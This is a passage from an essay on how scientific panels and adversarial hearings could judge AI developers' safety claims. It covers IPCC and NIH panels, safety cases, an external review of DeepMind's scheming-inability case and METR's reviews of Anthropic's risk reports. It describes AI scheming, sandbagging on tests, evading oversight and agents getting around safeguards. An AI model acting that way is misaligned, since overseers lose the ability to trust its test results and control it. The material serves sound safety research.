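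Outside experts then review a first draft, and experts and governments review a second. For the volume on physical science published in 2021, reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments, and the authors had to answer each one. Finally, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle takes six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

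Authors who can't agree may describe competing interpretations. They also have a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. These words make a forecast easier to check, but they can hide a split. If half the authors put the chance of an outcome at 95 per cent and half at 45, they might settle on "likely", the word they would have used if everyone had said 70. Somebody deciding whether to switch on an AI system would want to know whether the authors had disagreed.

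The US National Academies work on a smaller scale. Congress or a government agency usually requests a study and pays for it, and the academies appoint a committee of volunteers. A 1997 law requires the academies to publish the proposed members' names and invite comments. The committee hears outside experts in public but deliberates in private. Other experts review the draft anonymously, and the academies check that the committee has responded to their comments. A member who still disagrees can attach a dissent, though few do.

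Both procedures expose a draft to plenty of criticism, but neither makes anyone responsible for finding the best case against it. A reviewer with a serious objection writes it down, receives a written answer and normally cannot question the authors about it.

### What went wrong at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, ran a much faster kind of panel. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, used the science court as a model. The first of more than a hundred conferences was the 1977 meeting on breast cancer screening, which pre-empted John Bailar's proposed science court. *Consensus Development at NIH* (Jacoby, 1993) traces the programme's weaknesses to the parts of the science court that NIH left out.

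A committee spent 12 to 15 months planning each conference, writing the questions and choosing the speakers and the panel. The 10 to 15 panel members included researchers, doctors, statisticians and members of the public, none of whom were supposed to have taken a side. They listened to a day and a half of talks, wrote their statement that afternoon and evening, and read it to the audience the next morning, before a press conference.

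Speakers could not question one another, and nobody made sure both sides were present. Jacoby says the 1984 conference on cholesterol and the 1985 conference on chemotherapy for breast cancer both gave too little time to opponents of the treatment. Some chairs were doing research on the topic or had already taken a position on it. Because a panel had only one evening to write, it could end up recording whatever was easiest to agree on. In 1992 a panel endorsed keyhole surgery for removing the gallbladder, provided the surgeon was competent, but did not explain how a patient could find a competent surgeon.

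Jacoby's examples show that one-sided conferences lost credibility, but not that they reached wrong answers. Ten years after the cholesterol conference, a large Scandinavian trial found that lowering cholesterol with a statin saved lives among people with heart disease. Jacoby was also comparing a programme whose many faults had emerged in practice with a science court that had never been tried.

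One conference, on liver transplants in 1983, went well. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, needed to know whether to pay for them. The panel received a careful analysis of the evidence well before the meeting, both sides had good speakers, and soon afterwards Medicare agreed to pay. None of this required cross-examination, which suggests that preparation and good speakers on both sides may matter more than the right to question witnesses.

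Jacoby also wanted the panels to consider cost, ethics and quality of life, because doctors and insurers need to know about them. Kantrowitz would have objected that this again lets scientific judges decide policy. But Jacoby's complaint resembles the Minnesota farmers' complaint that a panel limited to the scientific question may not answer what most people are asking.

### Three warnings about cyclamate

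The academies gave sound advice about the sweetener cyclamate, and FDA ignored it for 15 years. *The Politician's Helper*, a chapter in a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes the case. In 1954 the academies' Food and Nutrition Board advised against the uncontrolled use of cyclamate in food because nobody knew the effects of eating large amounts of it for years. FDA nevertheless put it on a list of ingredients that experts generally recognised as safe, so manufacturers did not have to prove its safety. Americans consumed about 1 million pounds of cyclamate in 1958 and about 17 million in 1968.

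The board repeated its warning in 1962 and 1968. By then FDA's scientists were worried too. An internal memo of September 1967 said that the agency could no longer call cyclamate generally recognised as safe, but that taking it off the list would cause "difficult problems".

Sugar producers, who were losing customers to cyclamate, helped end the delay by paying for research on its side effects. Primack and von Hippel credit this research with leading to the discovery of bladder tumours in rats. In October 1969 Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, announced that cyclamate would have to come out of ordinary food. If Primack and von Hippel are right, research funded by an opponent of cyclamate led to a restriction that three reports from a respected panel had not produced.

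Finch also promised that people with diabetes or obesity could still buy cyclamate products as non-prescription drugs. The FDA's staff told him this was probably illegal, because nobody had shown that the products were safe or effective. So he appointed a medical advisory committee, about half of them federal administrators, and it supported him. After a congressional inquiry in 1970, the committee reversed itself, citing "new information" about tumours. Congressional staff found that the committee's first report had already referred to that information.

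The academies' board was independent but had no power to make FDA act, while Finch chose his own advisers after announcing his decision. A science court could not have forced a reluctant FDA to act either, since its rulings would not have been binding. But it might have made that reluctance harder to hide by asking FDA in public to defend the statement that experts generally recognised cyclamate as safe.

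In 1985 another academies committee concluded that cyclamate probably doesn't cause cancer by itself, though it might add to the effect of other substances. That conclusion weakened the cancer finding that had eventually prompted action, but not the board's earlier warnings. The board had said only that too little was known about cyclamate to let everyone eat it.

### Do panels play down risk?

A panel that needs everyone's agreement may settle on the mildest statement its members can accept. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reviewed comparisons of climate predictions with later outcomes. They concluded that scientists had underestimated the effects of warming more often than exaggerated them, a tendency the researchers called "erring on the side of least drama".

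Sea level is the clearest example. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.2 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2011, while the IPCC's central projection for those years was about 2. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel thought it understood that process too poorly to give a figure. The report stated the omission, but a reader who saw only the range could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The 1976 plan for a science court would have put ice flow on a separate list of questions that nobody could yet answer, where it would have been harder to miss.

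The same 2007 assessment also erred in the other direction, wrongly stating that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, although reviewers had questioned the claim. The IPCC has done well on the central question of whether humans are causing warming. It judged in 2001 that human activity had likely caused most of the recent warming, raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and called human influence unequivocal in 2021. Temperatures rose roughly as its reports had projected.

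Governments can also remove findings they dislike. In 2014 they cut figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary of an IPCC volume, though the figures stayed in the full chapters. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls government approval of the summary the IPCC's sharpest problem of independence.

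An academies committee on radiation split over how many cancers low doses cause, the question Mazur and colleagues used to illustrate a factual dispute. The committee's chairman, the epidemiologist Edward Radford, thought the majority's estimate was too low. Another member, the physicist Harald Rossi, thought it was too high. The academies published the report in 1980 with a formula that fell between their views, and printed both dissents. Ten years later a new committee, with better data on survivors of the atomic bombs, raised the estimates about three- to fourfold.

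The compromise had therefore understated the risk, but anyone who read the 1980 report could see that its chairman thought so. A panel on an AI system should at least make dissent among its members as visible. A minority that expects a catastrophe has information that a legislature needs, even if the majority turns out to be right.

### Two rules for scientific testimony

American judges face a smaller version of the choice between a panel and a science court when a party wants to call a scientific expert. They can ask whether other scientists accept the expert's method, or they can examine the method themselves.

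The first rule comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to show the jury the results of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The appeals court refused because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. A judge can apply this rule without understanding the science, but it keeps out good methods that are new. The result also depends on who counts as the field, since polygraph examiners accept lie detectors and many psychologists don't.

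The Supreme Court replaced this rule in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families believed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. No published study of women who took the drug had found that it caused birth defects, but the families' experts relied on animal experiments and their own reanalysis of the published data. Lower courts excluded this testimony because the experts' approach was not generally accepted. The Supreme Court told judges to assess the reasoning instead, and suggested what to consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, and how widely scientists accept it. The appeals court applied the new rule to the same experts in 1995 and excluded their testimony again.

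Chief Justice William Rehnquist feared that *Daubert* would require judges to become amateur scientists. A 2001 survey of 400 state judges gave this worry some support, since only about one in twenty could clearly explain falsifiability or error rates. The judges in Kantrowitz's science court would have scientific training, so the objection applies less to his proposal than to *Daubert*.

Courts using both rules admitted bad science for decades. Prosecutors' experts matched bite marks and hairs to defendants, and opposing lawyers could cross-examine them. In 2009 a committee of the academies reported that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person with high certainty. This is probably the best example of a consensus panel finding a fault that adversarial hearings had missed. However, many defendants couldn't afford their own expert,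 and an underfunded critic of an AI system might be at the same disadvantage.

A rule of general acceptance would make it very hard for a developer to win a hearing under a ban, because researchers have no accepted method of showing that a general autonomous AI system is safe. The questions in *Daubert* are more useful. Judges could ask how often a test for deception misses a system that is deceiving its testers, and whether anyone independent has tried to fool the test. But both rules only determine whether a jury may hear an expert, and an expert's argument can satisfy either one and still be wrong.

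### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that silicone had given them lupus and other diseases of the connective tissue and immune system. Each side had its own experts, and juries reached conflicting verdicts. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the federal judge coordinating the cases, appointed a panel of four neutral scientists: an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist.

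The procedure combined a panel with a hearing. Both sides submitted studies, and their experts gave evidence to the scientists, who then did their own analysis. After the panel reported in late 1998, lawyers for both sides questioned its members under oath and recorded the answers on video for use in later trials. The 1976 plan had not let the parties question the people who reached the conclusion.

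The scientists found no good evidence that implants caused the diseases. Seven months later a thirteen-member committee of the academies' Institute of Medicine, working in the ordinary way, came to the same conclusion. Two procedures are rarely used on the same question at almost the same time, and their agreement is some evidence that the hybrid worked. But both groups relied on mostly the same studies, so they would have shared any error in them. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, a danger that neither group had identified. A panel or court that rules on the harms people allege can easily miss others.

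The right to question the panel had some value. The plaintiffs discovered that one member had financial dealings with an implant maker during the panel's work, and asked Pointer to disqualify him. Pointer refused, but the plaintiffs could raise the matter in public. The panel's main failing was that it came late. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995, before Pointer appointed anyone.

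For an AI system, this hybrid looks easier to arrange than a full science court. It needs a judge or regulator with the power to appoint experts, and parties with enough at stake to question them properly. The experts would still need access to the developer's records.

### Two international panels on AI

The *International AI Safety Report* is the older of two attempts to give governments a shared scientific account of AI. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. A team of more than 30 wrote it, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior researchers, a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and reviewers from civil society and from companies, including Anthropic,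 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose systems the report assesses. The team took up comments "where appropriate".

Under rules the UK government published for the first edition of its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair decides any dispute that discussion can't resolve, and members of the national panel can have their differing views noted in a footnote or an appendix. This arrangement avoids the IPCC's line-by-line bargaining with governments, but it makes readers depend heavily on one person's judgement of which disagreements matter.

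The 2026 edition is most useful where it explains why experts disagree. Some economists expect AI to have modest effects on employment, and others expect wages and jobs to fall sharply. Bengio and colleagues attributed much of this disagreement to different views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can, so readers can watch for evidence on that question. They also assessed loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas.

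The United Nations panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has forty members who serve in a personal capacity. Its mandate is to document both agreement and disagreement among scientists. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, states that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating. The members describe the whole report as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point.

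Tucker and colleagues object that this smooths over the disagreements the panel was meant to record, and that the panel hasn't explained how it decides what to print when its members differ. The objection is strong. If a panel used the same wording to declare version A of an AI system safe, nobody outside the panel could tell whether a member had declined to endorse a remark about farming or the statement that people could switch the system off. In a science court, each side would have to accept or challenge that statement separately.

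The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) proposed better rules, under which an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes and approve the report by a two-thirds majority if it couldn't reach consensus. Governments instead agreed on a vague founding resolution that, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains, didn't specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure.

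The panel has also had trouble showing its independence. Four of its members work mainly for big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues, writing in July, found no published declarations of members' interests and no figures for what each donor gave. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest in September, after an investigation into the panel's links with donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links don't show that anyone changed a finding. But the 1976 plan would have let both sides object to a judge before the hearing, while the questions about this panel came after its report.

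Agreement between the two panels would also be weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people serve on both. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two senior advisers to the first, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the second. Condorcet's calculation gives a second opinion full weight only if it is independent of the first.

Both panels summarise existing research, and much of the research on leading AI systems comes from the companies that build them. Neither panel can order a developer to hand over the results of a failed test. Both report far more often than the IPCC, but their subject changes faster than they report. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a year after a report came out, AI would be able to complete tasks about three to eight times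 as long. A legislature can use a yearly survey to decide what kinds of danger to regulate, but not to establish that a particular system is safe.

### Who would have to agree before a ban ended

Bommasani thinks AI still lacks a proper way to form a scientific consensus. In this view, the *International AI Safety Report* gathers evidence and records existing agreement, but somebody also has to bring researchers together to work through their differences. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, take on this role. The conference would start with small pilots, using the IPCC's methods and leaving room for debate and uncertainty.

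Such a process would include far more researchers than a panel of forty. But most people at an AI conference don't study safety, and many work for AI companies. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends on industry money and would manage this much as NeurIPS manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. That works when a reviewer has a stake in one paper and can hand it to somebody else. It would be harder to apply when the question is whether the industry's most valuable products are safe.

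Bommasani also warns that parallel efforts could fragment a consensus. Condorcet's theorem suggests that such efforts could instead make the consensus stronger evidence.

The question of whose agreement counts became more pressing in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement doesn't specify which scientists must agree or how many.

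The threshold makes a large difference. Suppose "broad" meant 90 per cent, and the case for a system was sound, but each expert independently had only an 85 per cent chance of recognising this. With enough experts, the vote would almost certainly fall short and the ban would stay, whereas a simple majority rule would almost certainly lift it. But if an unsafe system fooled 80 per cent of the experts, a majority vote would clear it and the 90 per cent rule would stop it. People who fear clearing an unsafe system much more than keeping a ban on a safe one have a reason to prefer the higher threshold, but they should specify what that threshold is.

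In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate on the statement, the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark described a more workable requirement, under which the developer would have to satisfy independent experts with no money at stake that its system met a stated standard. Similarly, a reactor builder has to calculate that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely. This is closer to the aspartame board than to a consensus of the whole field.

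Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show that particular parts meet particular standards, not to prove that a plane will never crash. Nobody has worked out the equivalent requirements for a system that can do almost anything. Ball also argued that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would leave the research to one officially approved group. That group would hold most of the evidence and employ many of the people best able to judge it, so any expert consensus would partly be the group's opinion of its own work.

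### Whether scientific agreement comes too late

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the ordinary standards of science may be too slow for AI risk. She compares science to a court because both exclude some evidence that a perfectly rational person would use. This protects against bias but delays correct conclusions. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that scientists took about another eighty years to reach a consensus.

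AI changes quickly enough to spoil experiments on it. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found in a randomised trial that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When Cotra's colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025, the design broke down because some programmers dropped out and others changed the tasks they worked on. They didn't want to risk having to do their usual work without AI.

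Cotra nevertheless opposes lowering the standards. She expects that governments allowed to act on speculative arguments would produce vaccine bans and other harmful policies far more often than careful rules on AI. Similarly, a court that convicted people on rumour would catch some criminals sooner, but it would also make it easier for the state to punish its opponents. The US energy department's 2025 climate report, written by a few hand-picked sceptics, shows what an official can do when nobody insists on the usual checks.

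Cotra proposes producing evidence faster instead. Researchers already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards, and each new model gives them more to test. They can also track whose predictions come true, as forecasting tournaments do. Cotra thinks this could produce enough agreement to justify serious technical standards in time, but that the evidence would never be as solid as the evidence linking tobacco to lung cancer.

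The argument changes once a ban is in force, because the main harm from slow science is then the loss of a safe system's benefits, rather than a higher risk of disaster. A government that accepts Cotra's defence of strict standards could still act early by temporarily banning the systems because nobody has shown them to be safe. That reason, like the academies' first warning on cyclamate, concerns the state of the evidence, and scientists can agree on it long before they agree about the danger.

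## Challenges to AI developers' safety claims so far

For now, developers mostly decide for themselves whether their AI systems are safe, since the international panels on AI don't rule on particular systems. Since 2024, a few outsiders have disputed developers' reasoning in published reviews. Others have held structured debates about whether AI is dangerous at all. None of these disputes was a science court, but they show what critics can find and how much that depends on the access they get.

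### Putting an AI system "on trial"

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed something close to a science court for AI, which would in effect put a system "on trial". A developer would submit a safety case, and outside experts would submit a risk case against the same system. A regulator would read both and decide, ideally after several written exchanges and an in-person meeting. Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to fund the critics, so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case.

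The term "risk case" comes from the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because everyone involved assumed that a plane with some thirty years of service must be safe. The firm hired as independent adviser had approved the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents risk cases, so that the people writing them would look for ways the aircraft could fail.

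Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. But Haddon-Cave wanted the people responsible for the aircraft to write the risk case, whereas Clymer and colleagues want somebody else to write it. The Ministry's rejection of Haddon-Cave's proposal is therefore weak evidence against theirs. When an adviser signs without reading, that is a good reason to appoint a critic who wants to win.

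Clymer and colleagues divide the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

- Inability: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe given the restrictions on it, such as containment and monitoring.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
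- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges that the system is safe.

In one analogy, the AI system is a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant, is in jail or would not steal, or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety.

A critic needs different evidence against each argument. An inability argument requires the developer to show that nobody could get the system to do the dangerous thing, so a critic can defeat it with one demonstration that the system can. A critic of a control argument has to show that the restrictions could fail. A trustworthiness argument is harder for both sides, because a system might behave well in tests while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought developers would probably need fundamental research advances to rule that out. A deference argument has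 the same difficulty, since somebody first has to show that the adviser is trustworthy.

Developers can make inability arguments today, but only for systems of limited ability. Clymer and colleagues expected that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. The developer of a general autonomous AI would therefore have to rely on the other three arguments. The most thorough published challenge to a safety case so far concerned an inability argument, the kind that will be least useful as AI becomes more capable.

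### Six reviewers and a DeepMind safety case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They argued that a system could cause severe harm this way only if it could conceal its actions as well as the most skilled people can and understand its own situation, including how people were overseeing it. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then DeepMind's leading model, had done too poorly on tests of these abilities to be dangerous.

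Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed this argument as opponents, trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They did this because people who write a safety case tend to favour evidence that supports it. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI policy, though some had never worked on a safety case.

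Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that early opinions wouldn't influence the rest of the team. Two reviewers then checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work. They recorded their objections as defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and marked them on a diagram of the argument. The team also listed ways the model could cause harm, looked for counterexamples, and checked whether DeepMind's sources supported its claims. Finally, the team developed the three most promising criticisms into counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment.

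Many of the defeaters concerned wording. DeepMind's headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the text mostly discussed harm through scheming and called the model "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It also didn't explain whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. Mazur's exchange of letters fixed similar faults in the claim about power lines, and a few letters between DeepMind and its critics might have done the same here.

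The most damaging objection was to DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. DeepMind had argued from this that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues found two counterexamples, in which one bad change got past a company's ordinary controls without a skilled saboteur. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

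Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike counts as a counterexample by their definition. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with sabotage. But a saboteur could presumably cause the same kinds of failure, and one counterexample is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind stated it.

Barrett and colleagues thought the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini didn't reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the more important claim that the model would lack those abilities in use. One counter-case was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The other two were that DeepMind relied too much on human oversight, and that it had tested the product without giving evidence about how the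 organisation managed risk. DeepMind also expected its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months, but during that time its engineers would be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because they also make it useful.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the two sides never exchanged arguments. The reviewers had no access to DeepMind's internal risk analyses and did not test Gemini. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision, so some of their complaints about missing documents may be unfair if it was research. They acknowledged that the gaps reflected the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind.

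Many of the objections that members eventually raised were already on the lists they made after the first reading, especially the lists of more experienced members. A regulator with little money could therefore learn a lot by paying several experienced critics to spend a week reading a safety case separately. The counterexamples took longer because they came from a later search for weaknesses in the underlying theory.

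### Recording objections, and generating them with AI

A review like this one produces dozens of objections, and a later reader needs to know what happened to each. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) examined 46 papers and found that engineers record such objections, called defeaters, inconsistently and often leave out the reasoning. They drew up sixteen criteria for a good record and turned them into a standard card with six headings: what, when, who, why, where and how.

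Gohar and colleagues' simplest example is a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater, or reason for doubt, is that the wind may be rougher higher up. For the objection about CrowdStrike, a card might list DeepMind's premise about oversight as the target, the faulty update as the reason for doubt, and the name of the reviewer who raised it. It would also have space for DeepMind's reply, any change that would reduce the risk, and the risk that would remain. Gohar and colleagues also want people to keep the cards for rejected objections, since the reasons for rejecting them may stop applying when the system changes.

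In a science court, these cards could extend the 1976 plan's lists of agreed and disputed statements by adding why a side challenged a statement and what would answer the challenge. Gohar and colleagues have so far tried the cards only in two case studies of their own, neither of which concerned a leading AI model.

AI can already write defeaters in large numbers. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 defeaters that an AI had generated in an earlier study by Viger and colleagues. They challenged safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beam. One defeater was that the collider's safety case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss and assumed that this system would always give a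 timely warning.

Two experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it described the flaw, showed where it lay and explained why it mattered. Each expert gave the top score for "why" to between 67 and 73 per cent of the defeaters in each case, but often to different ones. On the cruise-control defeaters, their "why" scores matched 56 per cent of the time, while chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent. They agreed better than chance on the other scores, but never strongly.

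Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to score the defeaters, using those the experts had agreed on. Its predictions matched the experts' ratings fairly well. This saves labour, but agreement with two experts doesn't show that the objections they rated highly were important. Nobody in the study checked whether answering a defeater made the car or the collider safer. The evidence so far is that AI can easily write plausible objections, and that people find it hard to tell which ones matter.

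A critic could use that ability to raise more objections than a developer could answer. If each side had to rank its claims, as in Drexler's fact forum, a court could consider the critic's twenty highest-ranked objections and take up more only if some of those succeeded.

### METR and Anthropic

The research group METR has had much better access than DeepMind's reviewers. Since 2025 it has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that its systems pose little risk of catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods wouldn't hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

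In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed a version dated 11 February and then a revision it received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. Anthropic's case therefore changed during the review, which can't happen when a critic reviews a finished document once.

METR was more critical of how Anthropic assessed the risk that AI will speed up AI research, so that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion on this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used its models. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked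 the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR noted that much of the evidence wasn't public, and that it had seen some of it only through other work with the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, would suit a science court because its section on misalignment, which means AI acting on aims its developers don't want, rests on eight numbered claims that a critic could accept or challenge individually. Some would need sharper wording first, since nobody can refute a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" without knowing what probability that means. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that section in October, after a fairly light review that relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic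 could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

The main dispute concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold applies when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report said AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

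In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

This review was part of a larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

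METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's main index of ability gave 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

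With a range that wide, nobody could establish whether the true figure in July was above or below 2. Anthropic's public report treated the threshold as uncrossed because the best estimate was slightly below it, while METR thought readers should know that it might have been crossed. The two sides largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about how to report an inconclusive result. They would have had little to dispute if the policy had required the company to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise.

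The wording of the threshold also matters, because a judge would have to know whether it counts the total acceleration or only AI's share. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November reports. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose when a conclusion depended on something redacted. Anthropic redacted extensively, and METR reported that this removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

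Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help others do the same. But the public has to trust METR about the hidden part of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, and any forecast depends on that analysis. He suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the evidence. A court could solve this problem by letting judges read confidential evidence in a closed session. The judges might still disagree about what it showed, because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

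On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company's explanation that it based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A document dated the previous day said that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest release, probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the company's research as a whole and the earlier document a single model.

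Anthropic had already written in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and companies can be sued for misleading investors in such filings. The company therefore had other reasons to be cautious, so the filing does not establish that METR won the dispute. METR's staff also differed in how strongly they put the point. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works there, as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, while METR's review had called this plausible.

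METR is more like the investigator in an inquisitorial procedure than an advocate, since it agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk and never undertook to argue for one side. Unlike such an investigator, it has no power to demand documents and depends on the developer's permission, on terms that vary. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR discloses these terms, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful that an opponent with a legal right of access would not have.

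### Are these really safety cases?

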